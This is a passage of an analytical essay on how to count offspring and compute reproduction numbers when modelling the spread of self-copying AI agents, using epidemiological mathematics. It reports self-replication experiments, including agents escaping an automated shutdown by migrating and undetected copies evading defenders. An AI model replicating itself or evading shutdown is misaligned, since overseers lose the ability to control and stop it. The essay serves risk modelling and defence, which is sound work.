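# What Counts as Offspring When Modelling the Spread of AI Models and Agents

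## The parts of an AI system and the idea of a reproduction number

A model of spread is a mathematical description of a population whose members produce more members. Demographers use such models for people, and epidemiologists use them for infections. Both start from the average number of offspring that one member leaves. Researchers have recently begun to apply the idea to AI. Some test whether AI agents (models that can take actions through software) can copy themselves, and a few write population models of agents, as in *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026). All of this work needs a rule for what counts as one member and when a new one has appeared.

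The rule for what counts as offspring is obvious for people but not for AI systems. Suppose an agent copies its weights, the stored numbers that hold what a trained model has learned, to three machines. It launches the copies on two of the machines and leaves the third copy in storage. One of the launched copies then starts four subagents, helpers that each take on part of its task. How many offspring does the first agent have?

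The answer is three if we count files and two if we count launched copies. Six is also defensible if we count the agents running now that were not running before, although four of those six came from a child and so belong to the next generation. Each count is correct for the unit it uses. A unit is the kind of thing that a model of spread counts as one individual, and offspring are the new units that the modeller credits to one existing unit.

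### What there is to copy

Offspring are hard to count because an agent has several parts, and each can multiply without the others. The weights are files that do nothing until a machine loads them. Loading them creates a running instance, a model that can answer or act. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The prompt and the memory hold the agent's task and what it has read and written so far, so two copies of one model can be doing entirely different jobs. The running process is the program in execution. It disappears when the machine shuts down, while the files stay on the disk. The host is the machine, or set of machines, on which a copy is stored or runs.

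Commercial systems already keep these parts in different places. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a hosted service in which the harness runs apart from the environment where the agent's code executes. The two are connected by a log of every model call, tool call and result, from which engineers can reconstruct a whole run. The parts also depend on one another. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it neared the limit of the text it could hold, so engineers added resets to the harness. Someone who copied the weights without that harness would have the same model, but it would presumably finish less of its work.

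Researchers who test self-replication have to decide how many of a system's parts must arrive before a copy counts. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) set a fairly strict standard in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. A trial succeeded only if the system created a separate copy of itself with the same functionality, and both the copy's model and its harness were running on the target device and responding to queries. The group gave each of 32 systems ten trials, and 11 of the systems succeeded.

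Pan and colleagues mainly tested models whose weights anyone can download. An agent built on a proprietary model instead calls that model on the developer's server, so when it copies itself, it copies only the harness. A thousand such copies would add no new sets of weights, and the developer could stop them all by switching off the server.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) similarly defines a full replica as the model weights, application code and runtime environment, all on another machine or cluster. Neither definition mentions the agent's memory. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that whoever makes a copy can take the weights alone, the weights with the instructions, or the entire conversation so far. They are lawyers and a philosopher who want to know which AI to hold liable for a harm. In their fictional opening case, an agent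 starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and they ask whether that makes one agent or eighteen. Their answer depends on which of the copies share goals.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists the candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers considers for the individual behind a chatbot's replies: the model itself, a particular piece of hardware running it, the model as it runs in one conversation on any hardware, and the thread of a conversation, even if the model changes midway. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports experiments with six framings, including weights, instance, collective and lineage.

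These lists are useful to a modeller of spread mostly as a warning that a good boundary for one purpose can be useless for another. A model of spread needs a unit that can produce more units of its own kind. An AI model in the abstract may or may not be a candidate for having a mind, but it cannot multiply, because a million copies of the same weights are still one model.

### Five candidate births

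Five events come up again and again as possible births.

- A new running instance appears when a person or a program loads a set of weights onto a machine and the model there can answer or act.
- A copied weight file is a further complete set of the same weights in storage, whether or not anyone ever loads it.
- A forked process is a process that a running agent splits off from itself, with some or all of its current state, and that runs alongside it.
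- A fine-tuned derivative is a model that results from further training of existing weights.
- A distilled model is one that learns from another model's outputs, and so can resemble that model without containing any of its weights.

The opening case contains only the first three. Even so, the family tree changes shape with the unit:

| Unit | Offspring of the first agent | Offspring of those offspring |
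|---|---|---|
| Weight file | 3 | 0 |
| Running instance | 2 | 0 if the subagents share their parent's loaded model, 4 if each loads its own |
| Agent process, whether launched or forked | 2 | 4 |
| Whole acting system, subagents included | 2 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned or distilled model | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row follows the rule Crawley and Tanaka adopt. They count active systems, each consisting of the model, memory, tools and computing resources that together can set up further systems. Copying weights, moving a system or restarting one does not by itself add to the population. The population grows when there is another active system that can help to add more. A controller and its subagents count as one unit as long as they act as one system. This rule suits Crawley and Tanaka's question of whether a population of agents can keep expanding, but it would not suit someone who wants to know how many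 places hold a stolen set of weights, because it does not count the third machine in the opening case.

### From children to cases

The reproduction number, R, is the expected number of offspring that a newborn unit leaves in its lifetime. Demographers developed it to count children. *Perspectives on the basic reproductive ratio* (Heffernan, Smith and Wahl, 2005) traces it to work on human populations in the 1880s, and *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019) credits George MacDonald with bringing it into epidemiology in the 1950s. There it came to mean the number of people that one case infects. Heffernan and colleagues add a third use, within a single patient's body, where the unit is an infected cell. In all three uses, R is the number of secondary individuals that one individual produces, but what counts as "secondary" differs.

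MacDonald called the quantity a rate, which is misleading. Delamater and colleagues prefer to describe it as cases per case. An R of 2 means that one case leads to two more on average, whether that takes a day or a year.

"Cases per case" also has the same unit on both sides, which requires care when reproduction runs through an intermediate stage. In malaria, the standard example, the infection usually passes between people through mosquitoes that bite an infected person and later bite others. To get a number of people per person, the modeller has to follow the infection from human to mosquito to human. This is a closed cycle, the full path from a newborn unit to the next newborn unit of the same kind. Weight files have a similar cycle because a file cannot copy itself. Something has to load it, or another program has to copy it.

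Heffernan and colleagues give a formula that works from first principles. Let F(a) be the probability that a unit is still active at age a, and let b(a) be the average number of offspring per unit of time that an active unit produces at that age. Then

R = ∫ b(a) F(a) da,

where the integral runs over all ages from zero upward. If the birth rate is constant, R is simply that rate times the average active lifetime. An agent that launches one copy every five days on average, and that stays up for ten days on average, has an R of 2 (both figures are invented).

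R also depends on the surroundings. Delamater and colleagues cite a review that found feasible values for measles from 3.7 to 203.3, even though the unit being counted was not in dispute. The variation comes partly from how people live and mix, and partly from how researchers built their models. An R for an AI agent would likewise apply only to a particular set of hosts and defences. R also varies with the counting scheme. Cushing and Diekmann (2016) derive different reproduction numbers for the same population in *The many guises of R0 (a didactic note)*.

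### The simplest branching process

Forecasting from R requires a model of how one generation produces the next. The simplest is the branching process, which goes back to a problem about surnames. In 1873 Francis Galton asked what share of the surnames in a colony would die out if each man left a random number of sons. He counted only sons as offspring because his question was about surnames, which daughters did not pass on under the customs of the time.

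The set-up here follows the University of Auckland's *Extinction in Branching Processes*. One unit exists at the start. It lives for one unit of time, leaves a random number of offspring and dies. Each of the offspring then does the same, independently of the others and with the same probabilities. Write p₀ for the probability of leaving no offspring, p₁ for one, p₂ for two, and so on. The mean is R = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …

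If the current generation has ten units, the next will have 10R on average. Each generation multiplies the expected size by R, so a population that starts from one unit has an expected size of Rⁿ in generation n.

If R is below 1, the expected size of generation n, Rⁿ, shrinks towards zero as n grows. The chance that generation n has any members cannot exceed its expected size, because a non-empty generation has at least one member. So this chance also goes to zero, and the cascade (all descendants of one founding unit) is certain to die out, though it may grow large first.

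When R = 1, the expected population size stays at 1, but the cascade is still certain to die out unless every unit leaves exactly one offspring. The population size changes by chance, and once it reaches zero it cannot grow again. The average stays at 1 because a small and shrinking share of cascades happen to have become large.

Above 1, extinction is possible but no longer certain. Let q be its probability. If the founder leaves k offspring, then k separate cascades begin, and all of them have to die out. The probability of that is q multiplied by itself k times. Averaging over the possible values of k gives

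q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

or q = f(q) for short. The value q = 1 always solves this equation, since the probabilities add up to 1. When R is above 1 there is also a smaller solution, and the smaller one is correct. The reason is that the chance of extinction by generation n starts at 0, and each further generation applies f to the previous value. The results climb from zero and settle at the first solution they reach.

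In an invented example, each agent launches two copies with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4, so R = 1.2. The equation q = 0.4 + 0.6q² has solutions 2/3 and 1, and the smaller one is the probability of extinction. Two in three cascades therefore die out, even though the average generation size grows. The chance of extinction is 0.4 by the first generation, 0.496 by the second and about 0.548 by the third. The expected size of the tenth generation is about 6.2, but few cascades are close to that size, because about 65 per cent have died out by then and the rest average roughly 18 members in that generation. If the probability of launching two copies falls to 0.4, R drops to 0.8, the solutions become 1 and 1.5, and extinction is certain.

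R determines whether a cascade can survive, but not the probability that it does. In one example from the Auckland notes, units leave a mean of 3 offspring, a quarter of them leave none, and the extinction probability is 1/3. If every unit left exactly three offspring, R would still be 3, but the cascade could never die out.

### Why AI systems are harder to count

Human births are rare and well recorded, whereas model weights are easy to copy. People routinely copy them to back them up or to move them nearer to the machines that will use them, and many of those copies never run. Instances also start and stop quickly. In the story by Arbel and colleagues, the job takes twenty minutes, and some of the helper agents no longer exist when investigators arrive three months later. A raw count of copies can therefore be enormous even in a population that is not spreading.

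An agent that launches a copy usually keeps running and may launch more later. In the textbook process, a unit reproduces once and dies, which keeps the generations separate. Human parents also survive, but they have a limited fertile span, and demographers know roughly how long it is. An agent stays active until its money or access runs out or someone shuts it down, and there is little data on how long that takes. Without that data, we can't estimate F(a) in the integral for R. Agents' generations also overlap, so the size of generation n is no longer the size of the population on any particular date.

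Stored copies complicate the idea of extinction. The Auckland proof relies on a population of zero staying at zero. This can fail if the unit is a running instance, because the count can reach zero and rise again when someone launches a dormant copy (a stored file that can still be run). Unless the modeller includes dormant copies as a stage of the life cycle, "extinct" means only "not running at the moment".

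Finally, the basic process gives every unit the same probabilities p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, but descendants can differ from their source. Fine-tuning can make a model better or worse at whatever leads to further copies, and a distilled model may be much smaller than the model it learned from and run on far more machines. Crawley and Tanaka let a population grow by recruiting existing AI systems, so a new member need not be a copy of anything. They also drop the assumption that units reproduce independently. Their agents can work together to add new ones, and the chance of success rises with the number of agents, so the expected number of offspring per agent changes as the population grows.

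## Why one population can have several reproduction numbers

Two people can agree about everything that happens in a population and still report different values of R. This happens because, as Cushing and Diekmann explain, calculating R requires first deciding which events produce a newborn unit. All other events, such as ageing, moving to another host or shutting down, are changes of state in an existing unit. This decision usually changes R, but it has no effect on how the population grows or shrinks.

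### A cell that divides in two

A simple example is a cell that completes its cycle with probability p and otherwise dies. If it completes the cycle, it divides into two cells, and each starts a new cycle with the same probability p of completing it.

One way to describe cell division is that the mother's life ends and two daughters are born. A newborn cell then has two offspring with probability p and none with probability 1 − p, so R = 2p.

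It is just as reasonable to keep the name "mother" for one of the two cells and to call only the other one her daughter. The mother then has one daughter per division but may divide many times. She completes at least n cycles with probability pⁿ, so her expected number of daughters is

R = p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p).

A shorter derivation gives the same result. A newborn cell completes its first cycle with probability p. If it does, it has one daughter and then, on average, R more. So R = p(1 + R), which rearranges to R = p/(1 − p). This only works if a mother that has survived a cycle has the same prospects as a newborn cell.

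| Probability p of completing a cycle | R if both daughters are newborn, 2p | R if the mother persists, p/(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The two values agree at p = 0.5 and are always on the same side of 1, but they can differ greatly. If p = 1, the first formula gives 2, while the second gives infinity because the mother never dies.

A program that copies itself and keeps running behaves like this cell. Suppose that in each period it either finishes a copy, with probability p, or stops for good. After a successful copy, two identical programs are running. An engineer who follows individual processes through the system's logs would count the original as still running, with one child, which gives a reproduction number of p/(1 − p). Someone who only has a list of what is running at the end of each period can't tell the original from the copy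 and might well count both as new, which gives 2p. At p = 0.6, the engineer would report 1.5 and the other observer 1.2. A reader who saw these two figures for the same program could easily conclude that they described two programs, one spreading faster than the other.

The choice also leaves the chance of extinction unchanged. The invented agent in the earlier branching example launched two copies with probability p = 0.6, and its cascade died out with probability 2/3. If we count one of the two copies as the original still running, R rises from 1.2 to 1.5. The agent now has k offspring with probability pᵏ(1 − p), so the extinction probability q satisfies q = (1 − p)/(1 − pq). This rearranges to q = (1 − p) + pq², the same equation as before, so q is still 2/3.

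### Splitting a model into births and changes of state

Most populations have units in several states, such as stored, running and detected. A modeller can use a projection matrix, P, to describe how such a population changes. The entry in row i and column j is the expected number of units in state i one period from now for each unit in state j today. Multiplying P by the vector of today's counts in each state gives the expected counts one period later.

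To get R, the modeller has to split the matrix into two parts, P = T + F. The transitions, T, cover what happens to existing units: they survive, change state or disappear. The births, F, cover the new units. A group of newborns produces F offspring in its first period. Its survivors produce FT in the next period, FT² in the one after that, and so on. The lifetime total is

F + FT + FT² + … = F(I − T)⁻¹,

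where I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. This total is the next-generation matrix. Its entries give the expected number of offspring born in each state, according to the state in which the parent started. R is its dominant eigenvalue, which is the factor by which each generation outnumbers the previous one once the mix of birth states has settled down. If all units are born in the same state, R is simply the expected number of offspring.

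For the dividing cell, the matrices are single numbers and P = 2p. If both daughters are newborn, T = 0 and F = 2p. If the mother persists, T = p and F = p. Putting these into F/(1 − T) gives the two formulas in the table.

The same method works in continuous time, where T and F contain rates and the next-generation matrix is −FT⁻¹. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2009), in *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, give a step-by-step recipe for infections. They call the infection of a new host an "epidemiological birth". When somebody who already carries the infection becomes infectious, nobody new has caught it, so that event is a change of state. (Readers who look up the recipe should know that its T stands for transmissions, which are the births.)

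Crawley and Tanaka's model of AI agents is a more relevant example. In the version without collaboration, q is the chance that an attempt to add units succeeds, and κ is the average number of units that a success adds. In each interval, each unit adds κq units on average, and a fraction μ of the existing units disappears. Their counting rule treats a unit that survives the interval as an old unit, so T = 1 − μ, F = κq and R = κq/μ. With the invented values κq = 0.3 and μ = 0.2, R is 1.5. If we instead treated every unit present at the end of an interval as newborn, T would be 0 and R would be 1 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. The population grows by 10 per cent per interval in both cases. Crawley and Tanaka's condition for growth is q > μ/κ, which is equivalent to R > 1 under either counting rule.

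Some splits are harder to justify than others. For their model of a plant with a seed bank, Cushing and Diekmann discuss a split that counts one birth when the plant makes a seed and another when the stored seed becomes a plant. They compare this to counting both conception and delivery in mammals. They think the ordinary split makes more biological sense, but both are mathematically valid.

### Why the threshold does not move

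All permissible splits agree on whether R is above, at or below 1. This is easiest to see with a single state, where P is the factor by which the population multiplies each period. Since F = P − T,

R − 1 = (P − T)/(1 − T) − 1 = (P − 1)/(1 − T).

As long as T is below 1, the denominator is positive, so R − 1 has the same sign as P − 1. The choice of T only affects how far R is from 1. If P = 1.2, then T = 0 gives R = 1.2, T = 0.6 gives 1.5 and T = 0.9 gives 3.

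*Applications of Perron-Frobenius Theory to Population Dynamics* (Li and Schneider, 2001) gives a short proof, for any number of states, that a population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. The proof divides all births by R and leaves the transitions unchanged. Each generation then exactly replaces itself, so the altered population has a long-run growth factor of 1. The real population has R times as many births, which is more than a steady population needs if R is above 1 and too few if R is below 1. This reasoning works however the modeller separates births from transitions.

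Li and Schneider also show that R is always at least as far from 1 as the growth factor per period. In their numerical example, based on a plant that reproduces both by seed and vegetatively, the population multiplies by about 0.71 per period, while R is 0.375. Intuitively, someone who can change only births has to change them more to hold the population steady than someone who can change births and survival together.

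The theorem has conditions, and some of them could easily fail for AI systems:

- F has no negative entries, and neither does T. (In continuous time, T may have negative entries on its diagonal, because those are the rates at which units leave a state.)
- Without births, the population would eventually disappear. In matrix terms, the dominant eigenvalue of T is below 1, or below 0 in continuous time. A weight file that nobody ever deletes violates this condition, and the formula for R then breaks down.
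- The expected numbers of births and transitions per unit stay constant. In practice this means that the population is still small compared with the hosts it could reach, and that units neither help nor hinder each other.

T usually also satisfies the restriction that one unit cannot survive as more than one. Li and Schneider point out that their proof does not need this restriction, so a modeller may put some multiplication into T, provided that this multiplication cannot sustain the population by itself.

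Even when R is exactly 1, a population can grow if some states never lead back to others. Li and Schneider give an example with two classes, A and B. In each period, each A unit replaces itself and adds one B unit, and each B unit replaces itself. Every permissible split gives R = 1, but the number of B units rises without limit as long as there are any A units. This growth is linear rather than exponential, so neither R nor the growth factor reflects it.

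For continuous time, Diekmann and colleagues prove that R is above 1 exactly when the growth rate r is positive, and that R = 1 exactly when r = 0. Their proof replaced a textbook proof from 2000 that the mathematician Horst Thieme had found to be incomplete.

In *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* (2020), written during the COVID-19 pandemic, Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues say that R has many definitions, all of which should equal 1 when the expected number of new infections is constant. They leave open whether R should include imported cases that go straight into quarantine. Anyone counting AI agents would face a similar question about copies that start inside a sealed test environment.

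### Going round a closed cycle

A modeller also has to choose the stage of the life cycle at which to count. For a simple cycle, this choice does not affect R.

Suppose people or programs load a new weight file 0.5 times on average before somebody deletes it, and each running instance makes 4 new files on average before it stops (both figures are invented). One file leads to 0.5 instances, which make 2 files. One instance makes 4 files, which lead to 2 instances. R is therefore 2 whether we count files or instances. The figures 0.5 and 4 are not reproduction numbers, because each covers only half of the cycle.

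The reproduction number for a full cycle is the same whichever stage the count starts from, because the order of multiplication does not matter. Suppose each unit at stage A leads to *a* units at stage B, each of these leads to *b* units at stage C, and each of these leads to *c* units back at stage A. The product is *abc* starting from A and *bca* starting from B, and these are equal. This holds even if a stage lasts a long time, provided its factor includes everything a unit produces during that stage.

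Diekmann and colleagues use this freedom to simplify calculations. If people can catch an infection in several forms but can pass it on only in one, it is easier to start counting when they become infectious than when they catch it, and this gives the same R. In their example, R is the product of the probability of surviving the latent stage, the rate of causing infections afterwards and the average time the person stays infectious. *Structures of the Basic Reproduction Number R0 Across Compartmental Disease Models* (2026) also expresses R as a product of three factors for the standard model with a latent stage.

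The rule requires every line of descent to pass through every stage, so it no longer holds if running instances can also start other instances directly from an existing file. A count of new files misses those births because they create no new file. The modeller can still obtain a valid R from the files, but must now check a condition, and this R will generally differ from the R for instances.

### When the uncounted units multiply by themselves

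Cushing and Diekmann explain this condition with an infection that starts without symptoms. People without symptoms cause new infections at rate β₁, develop symptoms at rate η and recover at rate γ₁. People with symptoms cause new infections at rate β₂ and recover at rate γ₂.

If every infection is a birth, a newly infected person spends 1/(η + γ₁) units of time without symptoms on average. With probability η/(η + γ₁) the person then develops symptoms, and stays infectious for another 1/γ₂. Multiplying each period by its infection rate gives

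R = β₁/(η + γ₁) + [η/(η + γ₁)] × β₂/γ₂.

A health service may notice only people who have symptoms. It could define a birth as the appearance of symptoms, so that R is the average number of new symptomatic people each symptomatic person eventually leads to. A symptomatic person infects β₂/γ₂ people on average, none of whom have symptoms yet. Let E be the expected number of symptomatic people that one of these infections eventually produces, counting the infected person if they develop symptoms and all symptomatic descendants reached through people without symptoms. Then R = Eβ₂/γ₂.

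To find E, consider what happens first to the newly infected person. If symptoms appear, the count is 1. If the person recovers, it is 0. If the person infects somebody else, there are now two people without symptoms, and the expected count is 2E. Weighting the three outcomes by their rates gives E = η/(η + γ₁ − β₁), so that

R = [η/(η + γ₁ − β₁)] × β₂/γ₂.

This formula is valid only if β₁ < η + γ₁. Otherwise, each person without symptoms infects, on average, at least one other person before recovering or developing symptoms. If β₁ > η + γ₁, the infection spreads exponentially even if people with symptoms infect nobody. In matrix terms, the modeller has moved infections caused by people without symptoms from F into T, so the process described by T can now grow without F.

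The AI analogue is a defender who counts only detected copies. In this invented example, defenders detect each undetected copy at a rate of 0.1 per day, and each undetected copy stops for other reasons at a rate of 0.2 per day. A detected copy keeps making 0.4 new copies per day until defenders shut it down, which takes two days on average, so it makes an average of 0.8 further copies. All new copies start undetected.

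| Copies made per day by each undetected copy | R, counting all copies | R, counting detected copies only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.60 |
| 0.40 | 1.60 | no valid value |

In the first three rows, the two reproduction numbers agree about the threshold. In the last row, undetected copies make 0.4 new copies per day and leave the undetected state at a combined rate of only 0.3 per day. The formula gives −0.8, which is meaningless because the expected number of detected descendants is infinite. If the defenders improved and shut down every copy the moment they detected it, detected copies would leave no offspring. A defender who looked only at detected copies would then think the outbreak was over, but R for all copies would still be 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33.

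Missing some copies is a smaller problem than this. Vegvari and colleagues note that undetected asymptomatic cases do not bias an early estimate of R if they transmit the infection on the same timescale as detected cases. The problem in the last row comes from assuming that the uncounted copies cannot sustain the population on their own.

### The type reproduction number

People use the value of R to decide how much control an outbreak needs, even though that value has so far looked fairly arbitrary except at 1. According to *The pluses and minuses of R0* (Roberts, 2007), in many models R directly measures the effort required to eliminate an infection. If R is 2, halving all births would bring the population to the threshold.

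This calculation assumes that a control measure reduces all births equally, but many real measures affect only some units. Roberts and Heesterbeek (2003), in *A new method for estimating the effort required*, therefore proposed a threshold quantity for particular types of host, now called the type reproduction number. It is the expected number of units of a chosen type that descend from one unit of that type, either directly or through any number of units of other types, with each line of descent followed only as far as the next unit of the chosen type. The symptomatic count above is an example.

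In the third row of the table, R for all copies is 1.1, so cutting births by 9 per cent will stop the growth if the cut applies to all copies. If defenders can act only on detected copies, a 9 per cent cut reduces the number of copies that each detected copy makes from 0.8 to about 0.73, and R for all copies is still about 1.08. The type reproduction number for detected copies is 1.6, so defenders have to divide the output of detected copies by 1.6, a cut of 37.5 per cent. Each detected copy then makes 0.5 further copies, and R for all copies is exactly 1.

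In the last row, no cut would be large enough, because undetected copies can sustain the population by themselves. Epidemiologists call such a group a reservoir. Roberts and Heesterbeek wanted their method to identify reservoirs too, and pointed out that R alone cannot do this.

*Extending the type reproduction number to infectious disease control* (Shuai, Heesterbeek and van den Driessche, 2013) generalises that number to measures that target contacts between particular types. For AI agents, such a measure might block one route by which running instances reach new hosts while leaving other routes open.

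Cushing and Diekmann discuss a model of hospital infections that tracks both patients and contaminated rooms, where several ways of defining a new infection make sense. If the purpose of the model is control, they suggest listing the parameters one hopes to control and choosing F on that basis.

### Malaria and the square root

Malaria led to a long-running disagreement about which number to call R. *The Failure of R0* (Li, Blakeley and Smith?, 2011; the question mark is part of the name) compares two common methods using an example in which each infected person infects two mosquitoes and each infected mosquito infects three people. Following the infection from person to mosquito to person gives 2 × 3 = 6. The next-generation matrix gives √6, or about 2.45, if the modeller counts mosquito infections as births too.

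The square root appears because there are now two generations in each cycle. One infected person leads to 2 mosquitoes, then 6 people, then 12 mosquitoes, then 36 people. The number infected is multiplied alternately by 2 and by 3, which in the long run has the same effect as multiplying by √6 every generation. A cycle with three stages gives a cube root instead. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an invented chain for tularemia, in which a person infects two ticks, each tick infects four farm animals and each animal infects three people. One person leads to 24 people, but the matrix method gives about 2.88, the cube root of 24.

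Li and colleagues doubt that the square root has any biological meaning, and it isn't the number of people infected per infected person. But both 6 and √6 are useful for planning control. A health service that only protects people from mosquitoes must cut mosquito-to-human infections by 83 per cent, a factor of 6, to reach the threshold. If it can reduce infections equally in both directions, it must cut each by 59 per cent, a factor of √6. In the previous section's terms, 6 is the type reproduction number for humans.

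Diekmann and colleagues obtain a square root in the same way for an infection that passes only between women and men. They count each transmission as a birth, whether to a woman or a man, so the infection takes two generations to pass from one woman to another.

The cycle of weight files and running instances has the same structure. With the invented factors 0.5 and 4, R was 2 files per file. A modeller who counts both the copying of a file and the launch of an instance as births will get √2, or about 1.41, for the same population. Both values are correct, but one research group's 2 can't be compared directly with another's 1.41 because they count births differently.

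### Is R flawed?

Li and colleagues treat the square root as one of many problems with R, which they argue is flawed "in almost every aspect that matters". Their main example is a single model of malaria, from which they derive five different expressions for R by different methods. All five cross 1 at the same point but have little else in common. They report that most biologists they meet believe that a disease has only one R, and that crossing 1 at the right point proves a formula correct.

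Five years later, Cushing and Diekmann listed the paper by Li and colleagues as further reading. They do not argue with it directly, but their remark that different reproduction numbers "simply count different things" serves as a reply. On this view, methods can give different numbers without being defective, just as a count of households differs from a count of residents.

This answers the charge for 6 and √6, since each counts something, but some of the five expressions count nothing. One comes from adding 9 to the top and bottom of a fraction, and another from putting the difference between two terms into an exponential function. These operations preserve the threshold, but the results cannot be interpreted as numbers of offspring. So Li and colleagues are right that crossing 1 at the correct point does not make a quantity a reproduction number.

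Li and colleagues give another, more troublesome example. If each case of an infection causes 2 new cases per week and cases end at a rate of 1 per week (invented values), then R = 2. Adding 5 to both rates leaves the equation for the total number of cases unchanged, because the additions cancel, but R becomes 7/6, or about 1.17. Li and colleagues call the construction arbitrary and say that the new value is clearly not the average number of secondary infections. That is true if the extra events are fictitious. If 5 extra infections and 5 extra deaths per case really occur each week, then 7/6 is the correct average and 2 is wrong. The total number of cases over time is the same either way, so it cannot show which value of R is correct.

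AI services could easily produce this pattern. A system that restarts its instances several times a day generates many starts and stops that cancel out. If the modeller counts each restart as a death and a birth, R moves towards 1, and a fast-spreading population will look almost steady. Crawley and Tanaka's rule that a restart is not an addition avoids this, but applying it requires records that distinguish restarts from new launches.

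*Algorithmic approach for an unique definition of the next generation matrix* (2023) acknowledges that one model may have several admissible splits with different values of R, and looks for a procedure that selects one without relying on the modeller's judgement. A standard procedure would make published values easier to compare, but the events it selects might not be the ones a particular user cares about, so Cushing and Diekmann's point would still apply.

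Even if researchers agree on every birth, they may still have two candidates for R. In *The Cohort Net Reproductive Rate*, Coste, Sait and colleagues (2026) ask what a "typical" newborn is when newborns come in several types. The usual R averages over the newborns of one generation. Coste and colleagues propose averaging over a cohort, meaning the newborns of one date, because researchers can usually observe when a unit appeared but not which generation it belongs to. In their example, newborns of one type leave 2 offspring on average and newborns of the other leave 0.556. The types make up slightly different shares of a generation and of a cohort, so the usual R is 1.0792 and the cohort version is 1.0852. They prove that both versions have the same threshold, and that they are equal whenever there is only one type of newborn. The difference in this example is tiny, and would probably be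 much smaller than the error in any estimate for AI agents.

Li and colleagues also object that, in some models, an infection that is already widespread can persist when R is below 1, even though it could not have spread from a few cases. Bringing R just below 1 would then prevent new outbreaks without ending an established one. Relabelling births does not resolve this objection, because the sign theorem describes a small population whose members do not affect each other's prospects. Coste and colleagues accept that such cases exist, but note that R still generally determines the fate of an outbreak that starts with a few infected individuals.

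## Running instances as offspring

Most experiments on AI self-replication count running instances, a natural unit because an instance can do the copying itself. Researchers use three definitions of a new instance, and some ordinary events count as creating one under one definition but not another. The tests researchers apply are also often less strict than the definitions.

### Three definitions and their tests

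Pan and colleagues require a running, separate copy with the same functionality as the original. "Separate" means that the copy keeps working if the original stops. The same functionality matters because a copy that can do everything the original can might also copy itself.

Their test checks less than this, because a running copy passes if it answers a greeting. The researchers then delete the original and the copy, so no copy has a chance to reproduce. The copy's environment also has one GPU (the type of chip that runs large models), while the original's has seven. We therefore don't know whether a second generation would do as well as the first.

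*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition of a full replica as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, with weights, code and runtime environment all on another machine or cluster. In its main experiment, however, the agent runs as a service on a managed pool of machines. When requests pile up, the agent can tell the management software to run more copies of the service, and a trial counts as a successful replication if at least one more copy starts. The new copies don't have to leave the pool, and copies of agents built on proprietary models don't contain any weights.

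Zhang and colleagues argue that success rates are a poor measure of risk. Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both started replicas in all ten of their trials, but Qwen started more than the task required every time, while Claude never did. The paper's totals of 66 replicas for Qwen and 20 for Claude, or 6.6 and 2 per parent, are not reliable offspring counts because the main text defines the total as all replicas created, while an appendix defines it as surplus replicas only. In the second experiment, Qwen-2.5-72B has a total of zero even though it started replicas in eight of ten trials.

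Under the third definition, Crawley and Tanaka count active systems that can help to add more, even if those systems cannot copy themselves alone.

### Four test cases

The differences are easiest to see in particular cases.

| Event | Pan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Crawley and Tanaka |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instance restarts on the same machine | Not a birth | Not a birth | Not a birth |
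| An instance moves to another machine and the original stops | Birth | Birth | Not a birth |
| A service starts another replica to share its load | Probably a birth | Doubtful by the definition, a birth by the test | A birth only if the replica acts as a separate system and can help to add units |
| A copy runs but cannot copy itself | Not a birth by the definition, a birth by the test | Unclear by the definition, a birth by the test | A birth only if the copy can help others to add units |

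The disagreement is clearest for migration. In the second experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an automated process gradually shuts down the agent's service, and the agent fully succeeds if it sets up a new service that the process does not touch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in seven of ten trials. This score is sensible for testing whether an agent can escape shutdown, but the population may be no larger afterwards.

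A modeller can still count a migration as a birth if they also count the end of the original as a death. Suppose an agent moves ten times and then stops. We can describe it as one unit with no offspring, or as a line of eleven units in which all but the last have one offspring each. The average number of offspring is 0 in the first description and 10/11 in the second, both below 1. Counting ten births from the test scores without the ten deaths would wrongly suggest that eleven agents are running.

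Load-balancing replicas raise a question that biologists also face, which is whether to count new copies as offspring or as growth. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, discusses the quaking aspen, in which hundreds of apparently separate trees can grow from one root system. Some biologists regard this as one individual growing, because the trees are genetically almost identical. Godfrey-Smith replies that genetic novelty cannot be a general requirement for reproduction, since a bacterium that divided without mutating would then merely be growing.

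Like one of the aspen's trunks, a load-balancing replica relies on something shared, which here is the management software. A more serious problem for calculating R is that the number of replicas depends on demand. If traffic rises tenfold, the service may grow to ten times as many instances and then stop growing. Births per instance start high and fall to zero, whereas the calculation of R assumes they stay constant.

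Copies that cannot copy themselves are easier to handle. Suppose an agent that can copy itself makes 4 copies in its lifetime, and 30 per cent of copies share this ability (both figures are invented). If every copy counts as a unit, a new copy has a 30 per cent chance of making 4 copies, so R is 1.2. If only capable copies count, each makes 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 more of them. Either method works, but reporting R as 4 would be wrong. The calculation changes if the other copies help with the copying, as Crawley and Tanaka allow, because they then increase the number of copies made even though they cannot copy themselves.

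Some researchers require more than any of these definitions do. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) accepts that an agent could replicate by copying its weight file, but notes that a perfect copy does not lead to Darwinian evolution, so its models have to write the code that builds and trains their offspring. This condition matters for studying how AI systems might evolve. A count of offspring does not need it, because a population can spread without variation.

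### When people do the copying

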